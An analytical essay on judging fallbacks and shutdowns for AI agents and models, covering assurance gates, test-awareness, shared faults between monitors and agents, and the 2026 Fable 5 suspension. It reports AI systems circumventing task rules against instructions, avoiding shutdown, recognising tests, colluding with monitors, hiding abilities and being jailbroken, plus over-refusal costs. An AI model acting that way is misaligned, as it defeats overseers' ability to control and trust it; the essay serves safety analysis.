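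Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a "runtime assurance contract", a policy that fixes how an agent's authority changes as evidence comes in. The contract has six parts:

- a boundary that allows an action, denies it or requires human review
- rules on which software components may do which tasks
- rules for the next step, such as retrying, asking a person or stopping
- named people with authority over the agent, with limits on their workload and response time
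- a record of the evidence behind each step
- a set of mandatory checks, called gates.

The agent may act only if it passes every gate that applies, and an unknown result blocks the action just as a failed one does. For example, an agent that has drafted a medication order from an out-of-date list must refresh the list and then get a qualified clinician's approval. If no clinician is available in time, the order waits or the process stops.

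Other designs add risk signals into a single score, which can hide a serious problem. In one supplier's published example, the system intervenes at a score of 0.6. Requests for login details have a weight of 0.45, so a message that is 85% likely to be one adds only 0.38 to the score and gets through. Zabolotnii proves that when signals are either on or off, a score makes the same decisions as the gates only if its threshold is no higher than its smallest weight.

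Zabolotnii first tested the gates on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to change a file. Half contained a deliberate fault. The gates let through none of the 63 faults that they should have blocked outright, while the score at its published settings let through 56. The other 24 faults needed human review, and the gates missed seven of them until Zabolotnii improved the detectors. A score with better settings made the same decisions as the gates, because both used the same detectors.

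A harder test used 124 cases written by another company's AI model without access to the gates. The gates let through 35 of 79 faults. Some of these were faults the gates weren't meant to catch or came from errors in the test set-up, which left 16 misses among 62 faults, or 26%. In this small sample, the limit on where the agent could write held up much better than the checks that had to recognise something in the content, such as a password or a disabled test. Only one of the 16 misses got around the write limit, and the other 15 got past the content checks.

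In a final test, the contract's decisions matched the verdicts of two AI judges on all 72 actions an agent attempted in 24 invented episodes. So did those of a separately written system with the same abilities. The three tests show that engineers can build such a contract, but not that it prevents harm in real use.

Zabolotnii also warns that refusing by default can cause harm through delayed care, denied service, downtime and unequal access to scarce reviewers. After the improvement, the gates wrongly refused 2 of the 87 harmless cases in the first test. At that rate, an agent that attempted 10,000 harmless actions a day would be wrongly refused about 230 times, and reviewing those refusals at five minutes each would take about 19 hours of staff time. Zabolotnii did not measure these harms or the review time. A refusal is also a fallback action, so it needs its own acceptance criterion,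 especially in a hospital.

Some guards make harm less frequent but don't limit how severe it can be. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that RoboGuard, which checks the plans of robots controlled by language models, cut the share of unsafe plans the robots carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. Each unsafe plan that still gets through can do as much damage as the robot's strength and speed allow.

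### Software without a stopping distance

In the vehicle example, much of the limit on harm comes from physics, because a car cannot be 100 kilometres away half a second later. An agent with wide network access can delete records, send messages or start programs on distant computers within seconds, and stopping the agent doesn't stop what it has already started. In the formula c × r × t, the time may be short, but nothing limits the harm of a single action.

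Designers may not know what an agent can reach. Zabolotnii cites a report in which the developers of an open-source agent system describe how their agent found a way around the rules of its task environment, used it despite an explicit instruction not to, and saved it for later. An instruction to the AI therefore can't replace a boundary that other software enforces.

Restricting an agent's permissions can restore part of the bound. An agent that can only read a database cannot delete it, if separate software checks every request. But permissions that seem harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. An agent that may read customer records and send email can leak the records. Withholding either permission removes that danger, but the agent can then no longer answer customers by email.

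Operators can also limit agents to actions they can undo, or delay an action until someone has had time to cancel it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that withdraws an approval if the facts behind it change. In a scripted test of 42 cases, the system found 15 approvals that were no longer valid. It held back 14 of the actions but had to compensate for the other, which had already taken effect. Compensation can correct a mistaken payment, but it can't undo the leak of a medical record. Delays also make an agent useless for urgent work.

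Spending caps give the clearest numerical limits on harm. Suppose a purchasing agent can make payments of up to £200, at most ten an hour, and an accountant checks them every four hours. The most it can lose before a check is 200 × 10 × 4, or £8,000. A daily cap of £1,000 reduces the possible loss to £1,000 a day. But if a company runs 1,000 copies of the agent and they all fail in the same way, they could lose £1 million a day. To limit the loss from such common-cause failures, the company needs a cap on all the copies together.

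The cap also limits useful work. If the agent normally makes 100 purchases a day at £50 each, the £1,000 cap stops it after 20. A person has to approve the other 80, which takes four hours at three minutes each. Raising the cap to £5,000 would make these approvals unnecessary but allow five times the loss.

These restrictions do little to limit the harm that text can cause. A system that only answers questions may have no permission to change anything, but a reader can act on its answer. Bloomfield and Rushby see an advantage in systems built for one purpose. A medical advice system has no need to explain how to break into computers, so its makers can prevent it from doing so. In return, they give up the breadth that makes a general-purpose model useful for many other tasks.

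## The view that the criteria need knowledge of the AI that is missing

To judge a fallback for a general-purpose model, analysts would have to estimate what the model might do wrong and how badly people would suffer. Critics of transferring the criteria argue that nobody knows enough about these models to make those estimates. They give several separate arguments for this, so answering one does not answer the others.

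### Failures missing from the list

The FAA's conditional cap doesn't require a failure rate, but it does require a list of foreseeable failures. A system passes if the worst failure on the list is within the cap, so leaving a failure off can only make the system look safer. If analysts find nine failures that would each cause 0.005 expected casualties and miss another that would cause 20, the system passes a cap of 0.01.

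Engineers have standard methods for making such lists. In a hazard and operability study of a chemical plant, for instance, they ask what would happen if each pipe had more flow, less flow or none. Ziosi and colleagues write that general-purpose AI strains these methods, which engineers developed for bounded systems with predictable behaviour. Published lists of AI risks can help, but they may seem more complete than they are. Many databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the cases that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most serious ones.

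Developers promise little effort to find unfamiliar failures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other industries. Most of the companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None of the 12 commits to a process for discovering new kinds, and all scored 10% or less on that criterion. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more in practice.

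However, no industry has a list of hazards that is certain to be complete. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) write in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that they know of no hazard analysis method that guarantees finding every hazard. An AI developer could adopt the FAA's two rules for rockets, which require a methodical search for hazards and a person with the power to abort if something unforeseen happens. Analysts can also start from the harms they want to prevent and work backwards to possible causes.

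This reply is more convincing for a model with a narrow job than for a general one. A failed rocket's debris falls to the surface whatever caused the failure, so an unlisted failure often causes much the same harm as a listed one. An unlisted failure of a general model could cause a kind of harm nobody has considered. Many of the consequences also appear only after other companies have built the model into their products.

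### Capability thresholds as triggers

A trigger needs a measurable quantity that rises with the danger, such as the pressure inside a reactor's containment. Developers of the most capable models mainly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have promised further safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds are used as a proxy for risk but don't express the likelihood or severity of harm. If two models are equally good at finding security flaws, the one open to anonymous users is more dangerous than the one restricted to a few vetted engineers.

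Even a precise threshold can leave this gap. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is progress equal to a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This measures the speed of research and doesn't show how many people are at risk. OpenAI also defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of such harm the company would accept. Without a probability, nobody can compare the risk with a limit on expected casualties.

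Most triggers are indirect signs of harm, though. PG&E cuts off power because of wind and dry vegetation, which don't measure casualties. It can defend this because its records of past outages connect the weather with faults on its lines. AI researchers are trying to establish a similar connection by modelling how a given ability could lead to harm.

More information is available for estimating some risks than others. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, note that analysts of cyberattacks can use a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of data. For catastrophic loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system, they find no agreed way to divide the path to disaster into steps and no past cases to count. Tests of what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, are also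 too immature to provide the estimates.

Many developers avoid absolute estimates by assessing marginal risk, which is how much risk a model adds compared with existing ones. This resembles the comparison with not acting, but the baseline changes with every release. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth successor may be 2.6 times as risky as the original (1.1¹⁰), even though every release passed. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk across the industry could rise this way without anyone noticing.

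### xAI's limit on dishonesty

One developer did publish a numerical criterion for deployment. xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, issued a framework in August 2025 that covered malicious use and loss of control. To deploy a system, the company required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a set of tests that press a model to contradict what it otherwise states as true.

The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe caused by a model with harmful aims. A model that lies in 49 out of 100 tests would pass, and so would one that lies in only two, even if those two lies would conceal sabotage in real use. The rule has the form of an acceptance criterion, but nobody can tell how much harm its number corresponds to. The FAA's threshold of 0.01 was also set rather loosely, but it is at least measured in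 casualties.

Stelling and colleagues gave xAI some credit for defining serious misuse numerically, as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. They found no such definition for loss of control. They also considered xAI's commitment to a fallback heavily hedged, because the company says only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable". xAI scored 5% on measures for reducing risk, the lowest of the 12 companies.

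Their review is somewhat inconsistent. It quotes a second xAI limit, under which a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, but also states that no company sets measurable thresholds for its safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. xAI's grade covers its safety work in general, so it is weak evidence about this rule. A newer framework from xAI (2026), dated June 2026, divides the behaviours it evaluates into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities that people can use for good or harm.

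If a company publishes even a poor number, outsiders can see how lenient the number is and notice if the company loosens it, which they can't do with a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

### How many tests it takes to show that a failure is rare

A limit on total expected harm, unlike the conditional cap, requires a failure rate. Testing can supply one only for fairly common failures. Suppose a model fails with probability p in each independent trial. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest p they cannot rule out satisfies:

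(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. If a person needs two minutes to check each answer, checking 3 million answers takes 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high for a popular service, because a model that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day.

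The trials also have to be independent and representative of real use. If testers produce 3 million prompts by rewording 300 originals, and the model's failures depend on the original prompt, not its wording, they have in effect run 300 trials. The upper bound is then 1 in 100 instead of 1 in a million.

Real use can supply far more trials than a laboratory. A developer can release a model to a few users, watch for failures and then expand, as aircraft makers do with a new fleet. A service with 100 million requests a day collects 3 million in about 43 minutes. But the failures have to be noticed, and if monitors catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Early users bear the risk while the developer collects the evidence, and the first weeks may not include the unusual situation in which the model would fail.

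### Tests that a model can recognise

A representative test is harder to build if the model can tell that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

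The problem has become more practical with later models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found no egregious misbehaviour in early versions of the model. But the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

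Suppose a model recognises a share q of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests provide evidence about real use, so the upper bound on the failure rate becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − q))

If the model recognises 90% of 3 million tests as tests, the bound rises from one in a million to ten in a million. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real.

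But recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, just as many people drive equally carefully whether or not they see a police car. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals that seemed to represent the idea of being in a test. Misbehaviour rose somewhat in some cases, which suggests that recognition had some effect but did not explain all of the good behaviour. Testers can also make tests more like real tasks. Neither method gives them a reliable value for q, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

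### Faults shared with the backup

A fallback for an AI system often relies on more AI, such as a monitor that detects the fault or another model that takes over the work. If developers trained both on similar data by similar methods, the backup may share the fault. Reliability engineers often estimate such common-cause failures with a factor β, the share of failures that affect both systems at once. If each fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is about:

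β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

If p is 0.01 and the systems share no failures, both fail once in 10,000 cases. If 10% of failures are shared, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about once in 925 cases. The second system then reduces failures by a factor of about 9, instead of the factor of 100 expected from its separate test results.

Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen inside an AI company. They reconstructed a typical set of safeguards from public documents by developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. One AI model monitors coding agents, another filters most of its warnings, and people review a few dozen cases a week. The developers recognise that a monitor and an agent might collude because they are built alike.

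Safeguards can also weaken together without collusion. The same company policies determine what an agent may do, when a monitor raises an alarm and how carefully staff review code. Under pressure to work faster, managers may loosen all three. Agents also write tests and documentation that reviewers later use to judge whether the agents' new code is normal, so reviewers could come to accept an agent's systematic mistakes as normal.

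Developers can reduce the overlap by choosing a backup that works differently. A weaker model may be unable to carry out a complicated deception, and simple software that blocks payments above a limit shares no training data with any model. Testers can also estimate β by giving both systems the same difficult cases. But the estimate covers only the faults they thought to test, and the most worrying shared fault is one that neither the developer nor the monitor can detect.

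### Systems that may react to the fallback

A rocket flies the same way whether or not it carries a destruct system, but an AI model might behave differently if it expects someone to stop it. In experiments published in 2025, some leading models took steps to avoid shutdown or replacement.

Such a reaction could undermine both the trigger and the estimate of harm. If a model hides a dangerous ability to avoid new restrictions, its measured ability falls while the danger stays the same. Analysts also can't treat the harm of a shutdown as a fixed number if the model would change its behavior before the shutdown.

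The experiments used artificial situations, so they do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. A developer can also cut off a model's access without its cooperation. Existing criteria deal with people who react to a fallback, such as the many drivers who left Houston before Hurricane Rita without needing to. But those drivers were not trying to mislead the planners, who could see what they were doing from traffic counts.

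An AI system can refuse to stop without having harmful aims. Barrett and colleagues include a scenario in which a system disobeys because it correctly predicts that obeying would put the equipment it controls in a dangerous state. Its operators would still have lost control, and they might be unable to tell this case from a harmful one in time.

### What hazard analyses require of shutdown and rollback

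Researchers have begun to analyse loss of control with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from other safety-critical industries. It treats safety as a problem of control and can find dangers that arise even when no part has broken. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. For each command, they ask what would happen if it never came, came when it wasn't needed, came at the wrong time, lasted too long or ended too soon.

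Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. Their requirements for shutdown and rollback, which means returning to an earlier safe state, include:

- The company must never let its systems depend on the agent in a way that prevents a safe shutdown or rollback.
- If such a dependency appears, the company must restore its ability to stop the agent before the agent continues any work that affects safety.
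- If the normal shutdown fails and causes losses, the company must stop or isolate the agent by other means, such as cutting its network connection or cancelling its credentials.
- People or monitors must be able to detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the agent can carry it out. Otherwise the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output.

The last requirement is hard to meet with the safeguards they describe. Where public documents give a figure, human review starts about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. An agent that works for four hours and takes one action every ten seconds will take 1,440 actions, and the first will be about four and a half hours old when review starts. An automatic block can stop actions sooner, but only those it recognises as dangerous.

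Carlucci and colleagues also treat stopping a normally working agent as an unsafe action, so their analysis covers spurious activations as well as late ones. They had no operating data, do not report how often either occurs, and deliberately did not rank the dangers. They used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios, which they then checked, and they describe the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

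It is also unclear who would order a fallback action. In the public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a named executive who can allow a model's early use inside the company before a full audit, but nobody named as responsible for pausing a model or replacing it with a weaker, trusted one. Companies may have assigned this task privately, which outsiders can't check.

Even a person with the authority to shut down an AI system may hesitate. Barrett and colleagues describe operators who know they should take a system offline but don't, because their revenue or an essential service depends on it. The more people rely on a model, the more harm its shutdown does, so comparing that harm with the harm of not acting increasingly favours leaving the model on. An owner who never prepared a substitute could use the harm of a shutdown to justify running a dangerous system. The ban on such dependencies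 is meant to prevent this by keeping the fallback's harm low from the start.

### What AI safety cases lack

Developers could bring together their evidence about failures, triggers and fallbacks in a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed with those in established industries. They find that the AI versions focus on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. In aviation, engineers build the safety case from the start of design until the aircraft leaves service. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of many careful engineering decisions, not just because it didn't crash in tests.

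They also criticise how some proposals connect claims with evidence. One published template uses test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument for why those results are enough. A model might fail to carry out an attack in a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. A proper safety case would have to address each explanation.

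Feakins and colleagues want developers to start with hazards, assess and control the risk of each, and set an acceptable level of risk. Without this work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision the company has already made.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases assume clear system boundaries, a stable design and known ways to fail. But developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and a company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. Comparisons with an existing system may not help either, because that system may never have been certified as safe.

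If Feakins and colleagues are right, developers could close much of the gap by doing work that other industries already do. Lee and colleagues instead propose new templates that developers update whenever tests or real use reveal something new. These approaches are compatible, but neither can provide evidence that nobody has. Developers would also have to revise a fallback's safety case after each model update, since a trigger designed for the old model may miss the new one's faults.

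### How far interpretability has narrowed the gap

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal calculations. If it succeeded fully, analysts could look for failures before they happened and check whether a model was hiding something during a test.

The results so far explain parts of a model's behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced some of the steps a model took to plan a rhyme or combine two facts. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers went further in one respect by changing an internal signal and observing the effect on safety tests. In 2026, Lee and colleagues still wrote that the internal mechanisms of large networks could not be interpreted in causal terms. That claim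 is too sweeping for the behaviours researchers have traced, but it is still fair for whole models.

By late 2026, interpretability had therefore narrowed the gap more for triggers than for lists of failures. Researchers can train a detector, called a probe, to recognise an internal pattern that accompanies a known kind of misbehaviour. They can then measure its rates of misses and false alarms, which the policy test requires.

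An invented example shows how accurate a probe would have to be. Suppose a model deceives its user in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and a probe catches 95% of these cases but wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions. In a million sessions, it would catch 95 of the 100 deceptions and raise 9,999 false alarms, or about 105 for each deception it caught. Stopping every flagged session would reduce total harm only if a stop did less than about 1% as much harm as a deception. That may be true if the model is handling bank transfers and a stop delays the user by a minute, but not if the model is helping a doctor in an emergency.

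## The two views tested on withdrawing a deployed AI model

Stopping a single session delays one user, but withdrawing a model affects everyone who relies on it at once. Engineers who want to bound an AI system's harm from outside can estimate much of the harm of a withdrawal without understanding the model, because that harm depends on who uses the model and what they can use instead. Critics who think the necessary knowledge is missing can reply that the harm of withdrawal must be compared with the harm of leaving the model on, and that the substitute is often another AI model that nobody fully understands.

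### Ways to withdraw a model

Developers have milder options than switching a model off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list five kinds of response to a model that turns out to be dangerous after release:

- restrict who may use it, by blocking some users or keeping only an approved list
- limit how often people can use it, for instance with a cap on prompts per hour
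- remove abilities or features, for instance by filtering its answers
- forbid certain uses, or take away tools such as web browsing
- shut it down, which can mean anything from taking it off the market to deleting it.

A developer can also move users to an older model. In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer finds evidence that someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. Safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, keep the model, and everyone else gets the previous generation until the developer has fixed the problem. This makes sense if the danger comes from unknown users. In another of their scenarios, the model itself hacks into other users' requests to gain computing power. The developer shuts it down for everyone and doesn't bring back any earlier model before checking whether that model would do the same.

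Under a related proposal, regulators would require a "safe fallback" for important uses of AI, much as hospitals must have backup power. The developer and its customers would choose a weaker but more trustworthy model, or a system without AI, and test the switch in advance. A company that uses AI to detect cyberattacks might switch to an older model and put human experts on call. The case for making this compulsory is that a developer keeps the profits from staying online, while the rest of society would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. The proposal does not specify which models are trustworthy enough.

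O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown may itself lead to deaths in some industries. They want contracts to require backup plans and to relax uptime guarantees in emergencies, so that developers aren't pressured into restoring a dangerous model. They also expect companies to hesitate more as customers come to depend on their models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people could have relied on either. O'Brien and colleagues propose no acceptance criterion for a shutdown, and they say work on where to set the threshold is at an early stage.

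All of these options require control over access, and a developer cannot recall a model that anyone can download. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators instead restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies.

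### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

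The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, down to the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

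Fortune (2026) reports that the government first allowed Mythos 5 back for over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The losses were:

| Who | What they lost | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users | The model | 19 days |
| Approved US companies and agencies | Mythos 5 | 14 days |
| Other Mythos 5 partners | Mythos 5 | 19 days or more |
| Fable 5 users after its return | Some harmless requests, which the safeguards now block more often | No end date given |

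Most users had a substitute, because Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so users had little time to build around it. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure includes everyone with access and doesn't show how many relied on it. Losing Mythos 5 could have mattered more per user, since its users were looking for vulnerabilities to fix. A full account of the harm would include any vulnerabilities that attackers found first during the weeks of the suspension. Anthropic did not estimate users' losses in either of its posts about the suspension.

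The episode also shows how a narrow restriction can become a shutdown. The order covered only foreign nationals, and a list of verified US customers might have let many of those customers keep access. O'Brien and colleagues recommend such lists, but a developer has to prepare them before an emergency.

Nobody involved pointed to an acceptance criterion. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, almost no company could release a new one. When the government lifted the order, the commerce secretary said it had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Constellation Research's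 *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that US approval of such models has no set process.

If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the withdrawal was close to a spurious activation. But most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which had money at stake. The incentives are the reverse of those in a fire shutoff, because an AI developer loses revenue by withdrawing a model and so has a reason to wait. A government that orders a withdrawal loses little if it proves unnecessary.

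Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which makes it a fallback for a single request. Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities, but Anthropic says it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the safeguards still can't reach the dangerous abilities.

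The drawback is more false alarms. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, which tests models, saw Fable 5's debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9 after its return. BridgeMind blamed the rerouting, but nobody had verified the results.

### Releases that companies held back

Most other pauses in 2026 delayed new models instead of removing old ones. OpenAI's pauses between July and September mostly affected training and unreleased models. In July the company announced that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety standards in internal tests, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). The explanation quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new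 model over safety concerns*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", includes no number that outsiders could check. Two days later Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. It had also postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Staff must now wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Anthropic said that no incident had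 prompted the delay, and that it would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, so the criterion for resuming is the company's own judgement.

These pauses resemble keeping a rocket on the ground. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", and people who might have benefited from the models had to wait, but nobody lost a service they already relied on. So the pauses are weak evidence that a company would withdraw a model its customers use every day.

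Planned retirements are a better guide to what a withdrawal does to customers. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists dozens of models with closing dates and, usually, named replacements. OpenAI, for example, planned to remove the original GPT-5 and o3 models from its API on 11 December 2026. Programs that still call a model after its closing date stop working, although Google silently reroutes some to a newer model that may answer differently. TecAdmin collected the dates on 13 November, so customers had at least four weeks to prepare, whereas an emergency withdrawal may leave them no time.

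Retiring older models can also remove the substitute, because a developer that has switched them all off has nothing to roll back to if its newest model proves dangerous. A safe-fallback rule would therefore have to require the developer to keep at least one older model ready to run, with enough computers to serve everyone who might need it.

### What laws and company policies require

Zhang and colleagues compare the emergency rules for advanced AI in several jurisdictions. The duties they describe are mostly to plan, test and report:

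- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must define levels of risk and points at which they will test a model again. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
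- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is nearly identical but allows 72 hours for reporting. Repeat offences can cost up to $3 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.
- China's emergency law divides a response into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Guidelines of September 2025 apply these phases to generative AI and define four levels of severity.

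Zhang and colleagues suggest suspending access to critically dangerous models in the response phase of China's framework, but they found no such duty in the guidelines. None of the duties they describe requires a developer to estimate the harm of withdrawing a model. The American laws require developers to write a plan and follow it, but let developers decide much of its content.

Developers' policies focus on stopping a deployment before it happens. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of these policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes commitments to halt deployment if dangerous abilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of the 20 never published the safety framework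 they had also promised. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

Under these promises, a company has to consider only the model's danger, so it can keep them without knowing which hospitals or power companies depend on the model. It is also unclear who would act. Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named as responsible for pausing a model, or for the assessments of catastrophic risk that, on their reading, the law already requires.

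### An invented break-even calculation

The following numbers are invented. A model answers a million safety-relevant queries a day, such as questions about drug doses. Its developer suspects a dangerous fault and replaces it with a weaker model for 14 days. The weaker model makes one extra serious error per ten million queries, and each such error seriously harms one person. The expected harm of the withdrawal is:

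1,000,000 × 14 × 1/10,000,000 = 1.4 serious harms

Suppose that the fault, if real, would cause 1,000 serious harms during those 14 days, and that the withdrawal would avert them all. With p for the probability that the fault is real, withdrawing does less harm if:

p × 1,000 > 1.4, or p > 0.14%

A developer would therefore not need to think the fault likely. The result changes considerably with the assumptions:

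| Change to the example | Harm of withdrawal | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 0.14% |
| Withdrawal lasts 19 days, as Fable 5's did | 1.9 | 0.19% |
| Substitute makes one extra serious error per million queries | 14 | 1.4% |
| No substitute, and one unanswered query in 100,000 leads to serious harm | 140 | 14% |
| Withdrawal averts only half the harm | 1.4 | 0.28% |
| The fault would cause 10 harms instead of 1,000 | 1.4 | 14% |

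In the 19-day row, the fault's harm is still 1,000. Preparing a good substitute lowers the break-even probability from 14% to 0.14%, so the developer can act on much weaker evidence. This is the strongest argument for requiring safe fallbacks, and it holds even if nobody can estimate p.

The break-even probability is also about one in 714, so on average the policy would do less harm than inaction even with 713 false alarms for each real one. In practice the policy would collapse long before that, because 714 withdrawals of 14 days each would keep the model off for 27 years, and customers would move to another supplier after the first few. The calculation also depends on the developer repairing the fault during the withdrawal. If the same model returns unchanged, the withdrawal only postpones the harm.

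### Which inputs can be measured

The developer counts queries on its own servers, but it has more trouble knowing which ones matter for safety, because a hospital may use one company's software that runs on another company's model. Developers could require customers to declare such uses. O'Brien and colleagues suggest recording which customers are safety-critical, so that the developer can warn them first.

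Developers can estimate how many extra errors the substitute makes by giving both models the same stored queries. Showing that the rate of extra serious errors is below one in ten million would take about 30 million queries without one, because n trials without an error rule out rates above roughly 3/n. People would need to check only the queries where the two answers differ, since the substitute can't add an error where they match. If software finds a relevant difference in one case per thousand, reviewers would have 30,000 pairs of answers to read. This would take 1,000 hours at two minutes per pair, which is feasible for a large developer. The estimate is reliable only if the software notices every important difference. Many of the errors counted would also harm nobody, because a nurse or engineer would catch them.

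The length of a withdrawal is less predictable, because it may depend on politics as well as repairs. After Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic had to train a new classifier and satisfy the government.

The harder task is to estimate the probability and size of the harm from keeping the model deployed. For an ordinary fault, developers can measure these too. Suppose an update to the model in the example causes one extra serious error per million queries, or one a day. Rolling back to the weaker model causes only 0.1 a day, so the developer should roll back, even without knowing why the update failed. But a fault such as deception may do nothing for months and then cause a disaster, and developers have no past cases to count.

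The two views differ here. Outside estimates are sufficient when the fault is already causing measurable harm, but when the feared harm has never happened, those estimates cover only the harm of withdrawing the model.

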